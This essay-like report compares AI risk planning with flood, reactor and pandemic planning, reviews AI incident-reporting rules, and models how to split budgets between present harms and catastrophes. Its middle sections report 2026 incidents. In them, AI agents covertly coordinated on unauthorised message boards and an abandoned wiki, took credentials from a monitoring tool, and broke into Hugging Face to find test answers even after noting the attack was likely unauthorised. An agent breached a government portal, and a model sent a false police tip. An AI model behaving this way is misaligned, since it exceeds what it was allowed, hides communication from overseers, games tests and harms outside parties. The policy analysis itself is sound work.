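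Some people concluded that the Y2K repairs had worked, and others that the danger had been exaggerated. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that it had been exaggerated, pointing out that countries and organisations that had done little to prepare also had few serious problems. Many others could have spent much less by waiting to see what broke and then fixing it.

Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries often depended less on computers and benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already corrected. Some failures also show that the fault could do harm. The United States lost information from some of its spy satellites for several days. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 were wrongly told that their pregnancies had a low risk of Down's syndrome.

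Both sides may be partly right, because the fault could have been dangerous even if much of the spending was unnecessary. Repairing a bank's main payment system probably had a high marginal return, while checking every office computer may have had almost none. The quiet start to 2000 doesn't show which spending was necessary, because it would have been just as quiet whether a given repair prevented a failure or was never needed.

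A company could get better evidence only before the deadline, by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of its system and recording what failed. This test would show which of its own repairs were necessary and how long the other faults would have taken to fix after they caused failures.

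## What disaster planning can and cannot teach about AI

Disaster planning works best when planners have records of past events, a hazard that doesn't depend on what rivals do, someone clearly responsible for each defence, and time to rebuild after a failure. Flood planners have all of these, and reactor and pandemic planners have some. AI planners have very few, so they cannot calculate an ideal level of protection as the Dutch do for dikes. They can still copy much of what disaster planners do.

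| Condition | Floods | Reactors | Pandemics | AI catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past frequencies | Over a century of records | Few meltdowns, many part failures | A few cases per century | None, only smaller incidents |
| Hazard doesn't react to rivals | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| One responsible owner | Yes | Yes | No | Only while the developer controls the model |
| Time to rebuild | Usually | Usually | Usually | Perhaps not |

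### Where the comparison fails

Van Dantzig could estimate the likelihood of very rare floods from records of ordinary high tides because similar storms cause both. Small AI accidents may have different causes from a catastrophe, so planners can't extrapolate from them in the same way. Nuclear engineers could rely on the past failure rates of pumps and valves because those parts change little from year to year. AI developers replace their models every few months, so failure rates measured on one model may not apply to the next.

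An AI system might also defeat several safeguards at once, much as the tsunami at Fukushima disabled most of the emergency generators. This concern is realistic, since OpenAI's agents also obtained credentials from OpenAI's own security monitoring tool when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The biggest difference between floods and AI is that racing can raise the AI hazard, whereas a flood doesn't become more likely because a rival country builds lower dikes. On the Rhine, lower German dikes would even help the Dutch, because some of the water would spill out upstream.

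Suppose instead that developers in two countries each create a 1% yearly chance of an AI catastrophe that would hit both countries. One government requires thorough tests, which halve the risk from its developer and lower the total from about 2% to 1.5%. If the rival developer sees a chance to overtake and cuts its precautions until its risk reaches 1.5%, the total returns to about 2%. But the rival might become more careful if it had been cutting corners only to keep up. The government therefore has to predict the rival's response to estimate how much the tests would reduce the total risk.

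Counter-terrorism and cybersecurity planners have more experience with hazards that react to defenses, since attackers look for undefended targets. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) draws on both fields, and on pandemic planning, in its proposals for the US government.

Responsibility for AI is also harder to assign. Every stretch of Dutch dike has a manager, and every reactor has an operator. A developer can fill that role while it runs a model on its own computers. But once the developer publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can run a copy, and there is no way to recall every copy.

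Finally, there may be no chance to rebuild. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control of an AI system would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. An emergency response can help only in the first kind. For the second, Gruetzemacher recommends investing now in resilience, so that an AI system would have fewer ways to attack.

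### What planners can copy

The British government prepared for an influenza pandemic, but the one that came was caused by a coronavirus. AI planners know even less about what an AI emergency would look like, so they have more reason to build capacities that help in many scenarios. Offline backups, emergency power for hospitals and teams that can quickly isolate hacked computers would be useful whether the attacker was an AI system acting alone, a criminal using AI or a criminal without it.

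Rehearsals can reveal problems that a written plan misses. When Hugging Face tried to trace the July break-in with American AI models, the models' safety restrictions got in the way, and the company had to use a Chinese model, GLM 5.2, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions on security work. An exercise might have revealed the need for such access before an emergency.

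Independent inspection is useful for AI, as it is for dikes and reactors, because managers may overlook or hide faults in their own work. In a race, it can also help rivals slow down together.

### Plans and exercises for losing control of AI

Most detailed plans for an AI emergency are still proposals. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, recommends better protection for model weights and a stronger safety culture at developers. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests adapting existing international arrangements, which would be quicker than negotiating a treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board already coordinates responses to financial crises and could do the same for shocks caused by AI.

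Governments have begun to plan for AI emergencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The American government's AI Action Plan calls for adding AI to existing incident-response plans, according to *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). But The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, says that reporting is not the same as response, and that the United States has no federal plan for what to do when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

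The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has held a four-hour AI exercise with more than 50 experts from government and industry, and a follow-up in San Francisco. *CISA and JCDC Host AI Cybersecurity Tabletop Exercise* (2025) describes the scenario as an attack on systems that use AI, which is a different problem from an AI system escaping control. RAND runs exercises closer to that problem, in which participants act as senior members of the US National Security Council during an AI crisis. But RAND is a think tank, so its exercises don't show that the government has rehearsed its response.

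### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws when some of its agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on an unauthorised message board |
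| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff decide not to stop the test |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI responds to an outage the agents caused, then resumes testing |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has detected and stopped an intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own tests |
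| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports |

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied some private data. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI told the public within a day of finding out, but this was about eight weeks after its staff first noticed agents breaking the rules.

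The staff who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. This resembles the failure to learn from Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island, but here the warning didn't spread even within one company. OpenAI had also left its best monitoring system switched off for these tests. It later found that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

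OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use software tools. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also clarified who can stop a test and who can restart it, and paused some training.

OpenAI invited two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but limited what they could examine. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they studied events from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it responded. Fortune (2026) gives a shorter period, starting on 7 July. Either way, the investigation left out the warnings in May.

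### When the developer doesn't notice

Other incidents that came to light in 2026 show that slow detection can matter as much as slow disclosure:

- **A German wiki.** OpenAI's agents used an abandoned wiki to exchange messages for two months, producing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which adds that OpenAI's leaders knew weeks before the company said anything publicly.
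- **A false police tip.** An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October.
- **An Australian government website.** OpenAI waited a month after discovering that an agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*.

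A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could have shortened the delay in Australia, but it would have done little in Philadelphia, where most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the incident. Companies would also need to monitor their agents well and keep records that let outsiders trace an incident back to them.

### What developers have to report

Several reporting rules exist, but many of the incidents of 2026 may fall outside them. The table shows the position at the end of November 2026:

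| Measure | Status | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Take effect in early 2027 | Report essentially the same incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | Report serious incidents without undue delay |
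| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| American federal guidance of October 2026 | Voluntary | Preserve evidence, find causes, and share information on incidents and near misses |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill in Congress | Report dangerous capabilities and incidents within seven days |

An official in California's emergency office said the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena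 object that a report is meant to start an investigation, but a company may need a full investigation to establish those facts.

Other developers may learn little even from a reportable incident. A report under SB 53 must include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025), although the emergency office must publish a yearly summary from January 2027.

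The European rules have a different gap, because the AI Act's duties begin when a company puts a model on the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was for internal research only. OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office anyway. Fischer and Presta write that the office found the report insufficient and opened an investigation, but that it remains unclear whether the law required a report.

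The American guidance, from CISA, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a *control incident* as an agent taking significant actions, without being told to, that undermine limits its operator has set. The definition doesn't require harm to anyone outside the company. A *control near miss* is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. By these definitions, the Hugging Face break-in was a control incident, and it can be called a near miss only in relation to something worse, such as a catastrophe.

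These definitions would cover far more than SB 53 does, but companies don't have to follow them. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, though no federal law clearly requires them to. An official is designing a process for these disclosures.

### How aviation learns from near misses

In late 1974, the crew of a United Airlines flight misunderstood an ambiguous landing instruction near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no national system passed the warning on. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

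The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976, partly in response. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything that seemed unsafe, even if it caused no harm. The reports go to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA removes the names, warns the people who can fix urgent problems, and publishes the reports in a searchable public database.

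The aviation regulator also gives people a reason to report. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Serious accidents go to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, which decides for itself what to investigate.

AI reporting relies more heavily than this system does on companies to report on themselves, and the binding rules mostly require reports only after serious harm. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends changes that would bring AI reporting closer to aviation's. Developers would have to report near misses, including those in training and internal testing. Independent investigators would examine the serious ones, and other developers would learn the results. GovAI also proposes testing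 legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, because a frank report could otherwise help someone sue or prosecute them.

Some features of the aviation reporting system would be hard to copy for AI. NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year, so removing a pilot's name usually hides who was involved. But there are only a few leading AI developers, and a report about a swarm of a thousand agents would identify its source even without a name. Rivals could also learn commercial secrets from a detailed report. A reporting system for AI might need to share the cause of a failure and the remedy while keeping the details of the model confidential.

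Aviation lessons also last longer, because airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, whereas a fault in one AI model may not occur in its successor. For AI, reports about monitoring, staff decisions and emergency procedures will probably stay useful longer than those about a particular model's behaviour.

### Whether these were only security failures

A sceptic can reply that the Hugging Face break-in was an ordinary security failure. OpenAI told its models to hack, switched off many of their usual safeguards, gave them some tasks that may have been impossible, and ignored warnings. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's later tests also support the sceptic, because ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls could reduce its model's tendency to attack computer systems more than a hundredfold in the same kind of test.

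But OpenAI concluded that the break-in was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some continued after noting that the attack was probably unauthorised. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. Better security might have contained the agents, but it wouldn't have changed what they were trying to do.

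An ordinary failure can also be a precursor of disaster, like the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. Nuclear engineers could trace each step from the valve to a meltdown. Nobody can do this with similar confidence for AI, because a catastrophe would require further steps, such as agents continuing to run after their developer tries to stop them and causing vast harm.

This makes near misses much less useful for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. If reactors have 20 near misses in 4,000 years of operation, and each has a 1-in-100 chance of becoming a meltdown, we would expect one meltdown per 20,000 years of operation. Suppose AI developers have ten serious incidents a year. The yearly risk of catastrophe is about 1% if each incident has a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming one, but about 0.001% if the chance is 1 in a million. Counting the incidents more carefully would not show which figure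 is right.

The break-in can still change a reasonable person's estimate. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that developers will eventually lose control of AI with catastrophic results. If such a break-in is twice as likely when that will happen as when it won't, the estimate should rise to about 9.5%. If the break-in is equally likely either way, as the sceptic's argument implies, the estimate should stay at 5%.

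Better incident reports could narrow this disagreement. Arnold and Llerena want to know how much pressure the test put on the models, how the models' safeguards differed from those of public models, and how much effort it took to stop them. The sceptic's explanation becomes more convincing if agents reliably stop when staff intervene and normal safeguards prevent most break-ins, but much harder to defend if agents keep getting around stronger safeguards or resist being stopped.

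## Dividing effort between present harms and rare catastrophes

A government with a budget for AI has to divide it between harms that people already suffer and catastrophes that may never happen. Ideally, it would spend each dollar where that reduces expected loss the most. But nobody can measure those reductions precisely, so people disagree about which danger should come first and whether concern for one draws money and attention away from the other.

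### The case for present harms

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied that other AI risks were just as important and much more urgent. They argued that AI was already doing harm, which governments could reduce without waiting for a scientific advance. They also asked why anyone should trust a society to handle future AI if it would not do the hard work of handling today's.

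Present harms have victims who can describe what happened to them, and researchers can test whether a remedy works. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, studied how AI chatbots handled elections in Germany and Switzerland. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), reports that the chatbots' safeguards did not effectively recognise and protect regional candidates. A developer can fix that fault and repeat the test, but nobody can run a similar test on a plan for controlling a superintelligence, because none exists yet.

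Loi and colleagues also distrust calculations that multiply experts' personal estimates of extinction risk by an almost unlimited number of future people. They add that human rights don't fit into such calculations because, on many moral views, benefits to some people cannot make up for violating the basic rights of others. Shulman and Thornley's case for prevention holds even if only people alive today count, so the objection about future people doesn't affect it. The objection about rights applies to any calculation of expected loss.

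Finally, Loi and colleagues argue that concern about extinction benefits AI companies, which can present themselves as responsible while avoiding rules that would affect their current products. This argument was more convincing in September 2025 than it is now, because worries about catastrophe have begun to slow companies down. In 2026 OpenAI paused training and Anthropic delayed its next model. The rules these companies propose could still protect them from smaller competitors.

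The argument from urgency depends on when dangerous AI might arrive. Lazar and colleagues thought most people who signed the 2023 statement did not expect runaway AI to arrive soon. If it could arrive within a few years, as some forecasters now believe, preventing it is urgent too.

### The case for catastrophes

The main reason to put catastrophes first is their scale. If AI-assisted fraud and discrimination cost Americans a hypothetical $100 billion a year, the total over a century would be $10 trillion. At $10 million per life, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss 340 times as large.

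A catastrophe may also be impossible to reverse. A bank that underestimates a new kind of fraud loses money, changes its checks and does better next time. But if a superintelligence threatened humanity, people would probably get only one chance to respond correctly, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*.

Some preparation for rare catastrophes has to start long before the danger is obvious. If a vaccine factory takes five years to build and the first clear warning comes two years before an engineered pandemic, a government that waits for the warning will open the factory three years after the pandemic begins. By contrast, a government that starts working against fraud three years late can still prevent later losses.

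Catastrophes may also get too little attention because they worry the public less than present harms do. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. It reports that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health, whereas campaigns about extinction have not led to lasting public action. Politicians who follow public opinion then have little reason to spend money preventing catastrophes, just as they gain few votes from disaster preparedness.

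*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people shouldn't care about both present harms and rare catastrophes. They can, but a government that does still has to decide how much to spend on each.

### Who pays for each kind of work

Both sides say that the other gets too much money. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main donors to AI safety gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026:

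| Donor | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Eight smaller funders | $67 million | $202 million |
| Total | About $570 million | About $1.85 billion |

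Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. The figures also don't cleanly separate the two kinds of work. The OpenAI Foundation's programme covers AI's effects on young people, which are a present harm, and Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general.

No similar list seems to exist for present harms. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current effects. In October 2025, a group that included the Ford and MacArthur foundations launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme. That is $100 million a year, or about a twentieth of what the AI safety donors expect to give in 2026. Loi and colleagues therefore have good reason to say that long-term risks receive outsized resources, at least from donors.

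But donors pay for only part of the work. Banks spend their own money to stop fraud, online platforms pay staff to remove abusive images, and government agencies enforce laws against discrimination. AI companies also fund safety research, some of it on catastrophes. Nobody appears to have added up all this spending.

People who worry about catastrophes usually compare spending with the size of the danger. Stanford GSB (2026) reports Jones's view that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing AI risk. The donors' $1.85 billion is about 0.6% of that. Jones's model appears to undercount the cost of such a programme, so the gap doesn't prove that spending should rise a hundredfold. Donations have also more than tripled in a year, which may have used up some of the best funding opportunities, since it takes time to train researchers and start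 organisations.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

Critics of the extinction debate often say it distracts from present harms. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, explain how this could happen. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers and funders have limited time and money, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. If extinction gets more attention, less remains for surveillance, job losses and biased decisions.

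In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether this distraction occurs in public opinion. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that they read alike. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

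The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some results will look significant by chance, and the last column accounts for this.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
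| Same | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Same | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Same | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Same | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, and the larger third experiment did not replicate that drop. Judging from that experiment's published p-value, the true effect on perceived impact probably lies between −0.2 and +0.4 points, so any distraction was small. Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

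The commentary *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding from this study that the distraction claim is simply untrue. Participants rated each danger separately, so scoring one highly didn't force them to score the other lower, as dividing a fixed budget would. They also read a few headlines once, while real news coverage continues for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the study leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

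A small change to the experiment would test the claim more directly. After reading the headlines, participants could divide $100 between work on present harms and work on catastrophes. In a second version, legislative staff could divide a year's hearings between the two.

### What happens to laws and budgets

The evidence on lawmakers is weaker, but it doesn't show that they have stopped addressing present harms. Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

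These examples don't show what politicians would have done if nobody had talked about extinction. Newsom might have signed more bills on present harms. Both sides also have an interest in the answer. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, while AlgorithmWatch campaigns mainly on present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased and abusive material from training data may reduce present harms, but some accounts of existential risk imply it would do little to prevent extinction. A research team that spends a month on this filtering cannot spend that month working on how to control more powerful models.

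It is also unclear which work loses funding when donors give more to preventing AI catastrophes. Coefficient supports about a dozen causes, including AI safety, and also gives to the Against Malaria Foundation. An extra dollar for AI safety may therefore come from malaria prevention rather than from research on biased algorithms. Other work would still lose money, but that work would be outside AI.

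### How smaller harms could add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University argues that present harms can lead to catastrophe, though the debate so far treats the two as separate problems. She contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, in which a superintelligence suddenly destroys or disempowers humanity, with an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it cannot recover from a shock.

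In her example, set in 2040, fake media have destroyed people's trust in what they see, and criminals regularly break into household devices. Governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments cannot coordinate a response because each is struggling with its own crisis and broken infrastructure. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

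No single AI system in this scenario is powerful enough to end civilisation. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that AI's present effects could make other existential risks worse. Loi and colleagues describe a similar chain, in which human rights violations weaken democracies, which then cannot cooperate against a larger threat.

A calculation with invented figures shows why this could matter for a budget. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a huge attack on power grids. In a society with strong institutions, one such attack in 1,000 leads to permanent collapse, but in a weakened society one in 50 does. The yearly chance of collapse is 1 in 50,000 in the strong society and 1 in 2,500 in the weak one. Keeping institutions strong would prevent most of the danger, even if nobody foresaw the attack.

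Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is much more connected, so a local crisis can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. Her reply shows that a shock can become global, but not that the damage would be permanent. The world economy recovered from Covid-19, partly because those connections let countries share vaccines and research.

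A second objection is that nobody can predict how so many small harms would interact. Kasirzadeh answers that governments should monitor these harms for signs of collapse, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She also wants researchers to simulate how the harms interact. Until they do, her scenario describes a possible route to catastrophe without showing how likely it is.

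Even if Kasirzadeh is right, not every present harm belongs in a budget for preventing catastrophes. A biased hiring program can cause serious injustice without making a society much less able to survive a blackout. She says that not all social risks have existential implications. People who work on such harms need to defend that work on its own merits.

### Measures that serve both aims

Some measures reduce both present harms and the danger of catastrophe, some help with only one, and a few help with one at the expense of the other:

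| Measure | Effect on present harms | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Security for models and computer systems | Prevents theft and fraud | Makes it harder to steal a dangerous model, or for one to escape |
| Incident reporting | Helps victims and regulators discover harm | Reveals failures of control early |
| Liability for damage | Compensates victims and rewards care | Rewards care, but only up to what a company can pay |
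| Bias audits of hiring software | Reduce discrimination | Little |
| Rules for removing abusive images | Protect victims | Little |
| Waiting period before a new model helps build its successor | Little | Gives safety work more time |
| Inspectors who can verify an international halt | Little | Make a halt more credible |
| Restrictions on publishing models | May hide faults and strengthen monopolies | Limit the number of copies that nobody controls |

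The last row is based on an example from Richards and colleagues. They accept that restricting open release makes sense as protection against an AI that spreads beyond human control, but warn that the restrictions could obstruct efforts to make AI more transparent and competitive.

Liability works less well for catastrophes than for ordinary harm. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could take a precaution that costs $20 billion and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $100 billion to society. But the company can lose at most its own value, so the precaution is worth only $10 billion to its owners, and they have no financial reason to pay for it. Compulsory insurance or direct regulation would have to supply the missing incentive.

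Reporting rules serve both aims only if they cover early failures of control as well as harms such as fraud and discrimination.

Separate budgets for present harms and rare catastrophes can lead a government to reject measures that help with both. Imagine a $1 billion security programme that prevents $700 million of fraud and reduces the expected loss from catastrophes by $600 million. A department responsible for only one of these problems would reject the programme, although it is worth $300 million more than it costs.

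The two camps may also be able to work together without agreeing about priorities. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) mention algorithm audits and bans on military AI as areas where the two camps' concerns overlap. The two researchers think an alliance is possible but perhaps unlikely, because some critics believe that people who warn of extinction have a hidden agenda.

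### Why a risk matrix is a poor guide to spending

Many organisations compare dangers on a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. In a matrix for AI, Sætra and Danaher placed human extinction from runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, bias at extremely high likelihood but lower impact, and environmental damage from data centres at high likelihood and medium or low impact. They stress that these positions are hypothetical, and they wanted the matrix to help people discuss their disagreements, not to set a budget.

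A government that used a risk matrix to set a budget could easily go wrong. A common method is to score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. Runaway AI might get 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact, which makes 10. Bias might get 5 for likelihood and 3 for impact, which makes 15, so bias would rank first.

But these scores can be the same for very different risks. A matrix could label probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in a million both "low". If bias is certain to cost $100 billion and extinction would cost Americans $3.4 quadrillion, extinction has the larger expected loss whenever its probability is above about 1 in 34,000. Its expected loss is 340 times that of bias at a probability of 1 in 100, but about a thirtieth at 1 in a million.

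Even with exact figures on both axes, a matrix would not show how much additional money can achieve. Sætra and Danaher list "scope for further improvement in control" among the things to assess before drawing a matrix, but neither axis shows it. A matrix also gives each danger its own position, so it cannot show that one danger makes another worse, or that a single security programme would reduce several at once.

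### Dividing 100 units of effort

A simple model shows what a government would need to know instead. Suppose it has 100 units to spend, with *x* going to catastrophe work and the rest to present harms. Both kinds of work have square-root returns, so four times the money achieves only twice as much. If *a* and *b* measure how effective the two kinds of work are, the total benefit is:

a√x + b√(100 − x)

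The next unit achieves a/(2√x) if it goes to catastrophe work and b/(2√(100 − x)) if it goes to present harms. At the best split these are equal, which gives:

x / (100 − x) = (a/b)²

If catastrophe work is three times as effective, *a* is 3 and *b* is 1. The ratio is then 9 to 1, so catastrophe work gets 90 units and present harms get 10. The total benefit is 31.6, compared with 30 if all the money went to catastrophe work and 28.3 if each got half.

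Now suppose the government doesn't know which kind of work is more effective. Two cases are equally likely: *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, or *a* is 1 and *b* is 3. Each kind of work then has an average effectiveness of 2, so the best split is 50–50, with an average benefit of 28.3. A government that kept the 90–10 split would get 31.6 if it was right about catastrophe work and 19.0 if it was wrong, an average of 25.3.

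The next table separates the effects of diminishing returns and uncertainty. With constant returns, every unit achieves as much as the one before.

| | Constant returns | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe work is three times as effective | 100–0 | 90–10 |
| Either kind is equally likely to be three times as effective | Every split is equally good on average | 50–50 |

Diminishing returns are the reason to spend anything on the less effective kind of work, because the first few units of effort achieve a lot. Uncertainty moves the split from 90–10 to 50–50 by making the two kinds equally effective on average. Without diminishing returns, a government that cares only about the average result would have no reason to divide its money, even under uncertainty.

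Uncertainty doesn't always lead to an even split. Suppose the government knows that the effectiveness of present-harm work is 1, while that of catastrophe work is equally likely to be 3 or one third. The average for catastrophe work is about 1.67, so it should get 74 units. People who say that nobody knows what works therefore have to say whether they are unsure about both kinds of work or only one.

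In the case with the 50–50 split, a government that knew which kind of work was better could get a benefit of 28.3 from 80 units, the same as it expects from 100 units without knowing. It should therefore be willing to spend up to 20 units on research that would settle the question.

Racing can also change the split. If developers respond to safer methods by speeding up, and this cancels a quarter of the benefit, the effectiveness of catastrophe work falls from 3 to 2.25 and its share falls from 90 units to about 84. This applies to safety research that developers can use to move faster, but much less to vaccines or emergency power for hospitals.

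Other funders' spending matters even more. Suppose the two kinds of work are equally effective, and other funders already spend 60 units on catastrophes and 140 on present harms. With the government's 100 units the total is 300, and the best division is 150 each, so the government should give 90 units to catastrophe work and 10 to present harms. If the other funders' amounts were reversed, it should give 10 to catastrophe work and 90 to present harms. It therefore matters that nobody has added up what companies, governments and donors spend.

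The model leaves out the objection that benefits to some people can't justify violating the rights of others. A government could partly address this objection by guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of protection before it compares costs and benefits, as the Netherlands does with floods. In the case where catastrophe work is known to be three times as effective, reserving 20 units for present harms would reduce the total benefit by about 1%, from 31.6 to 31.3.
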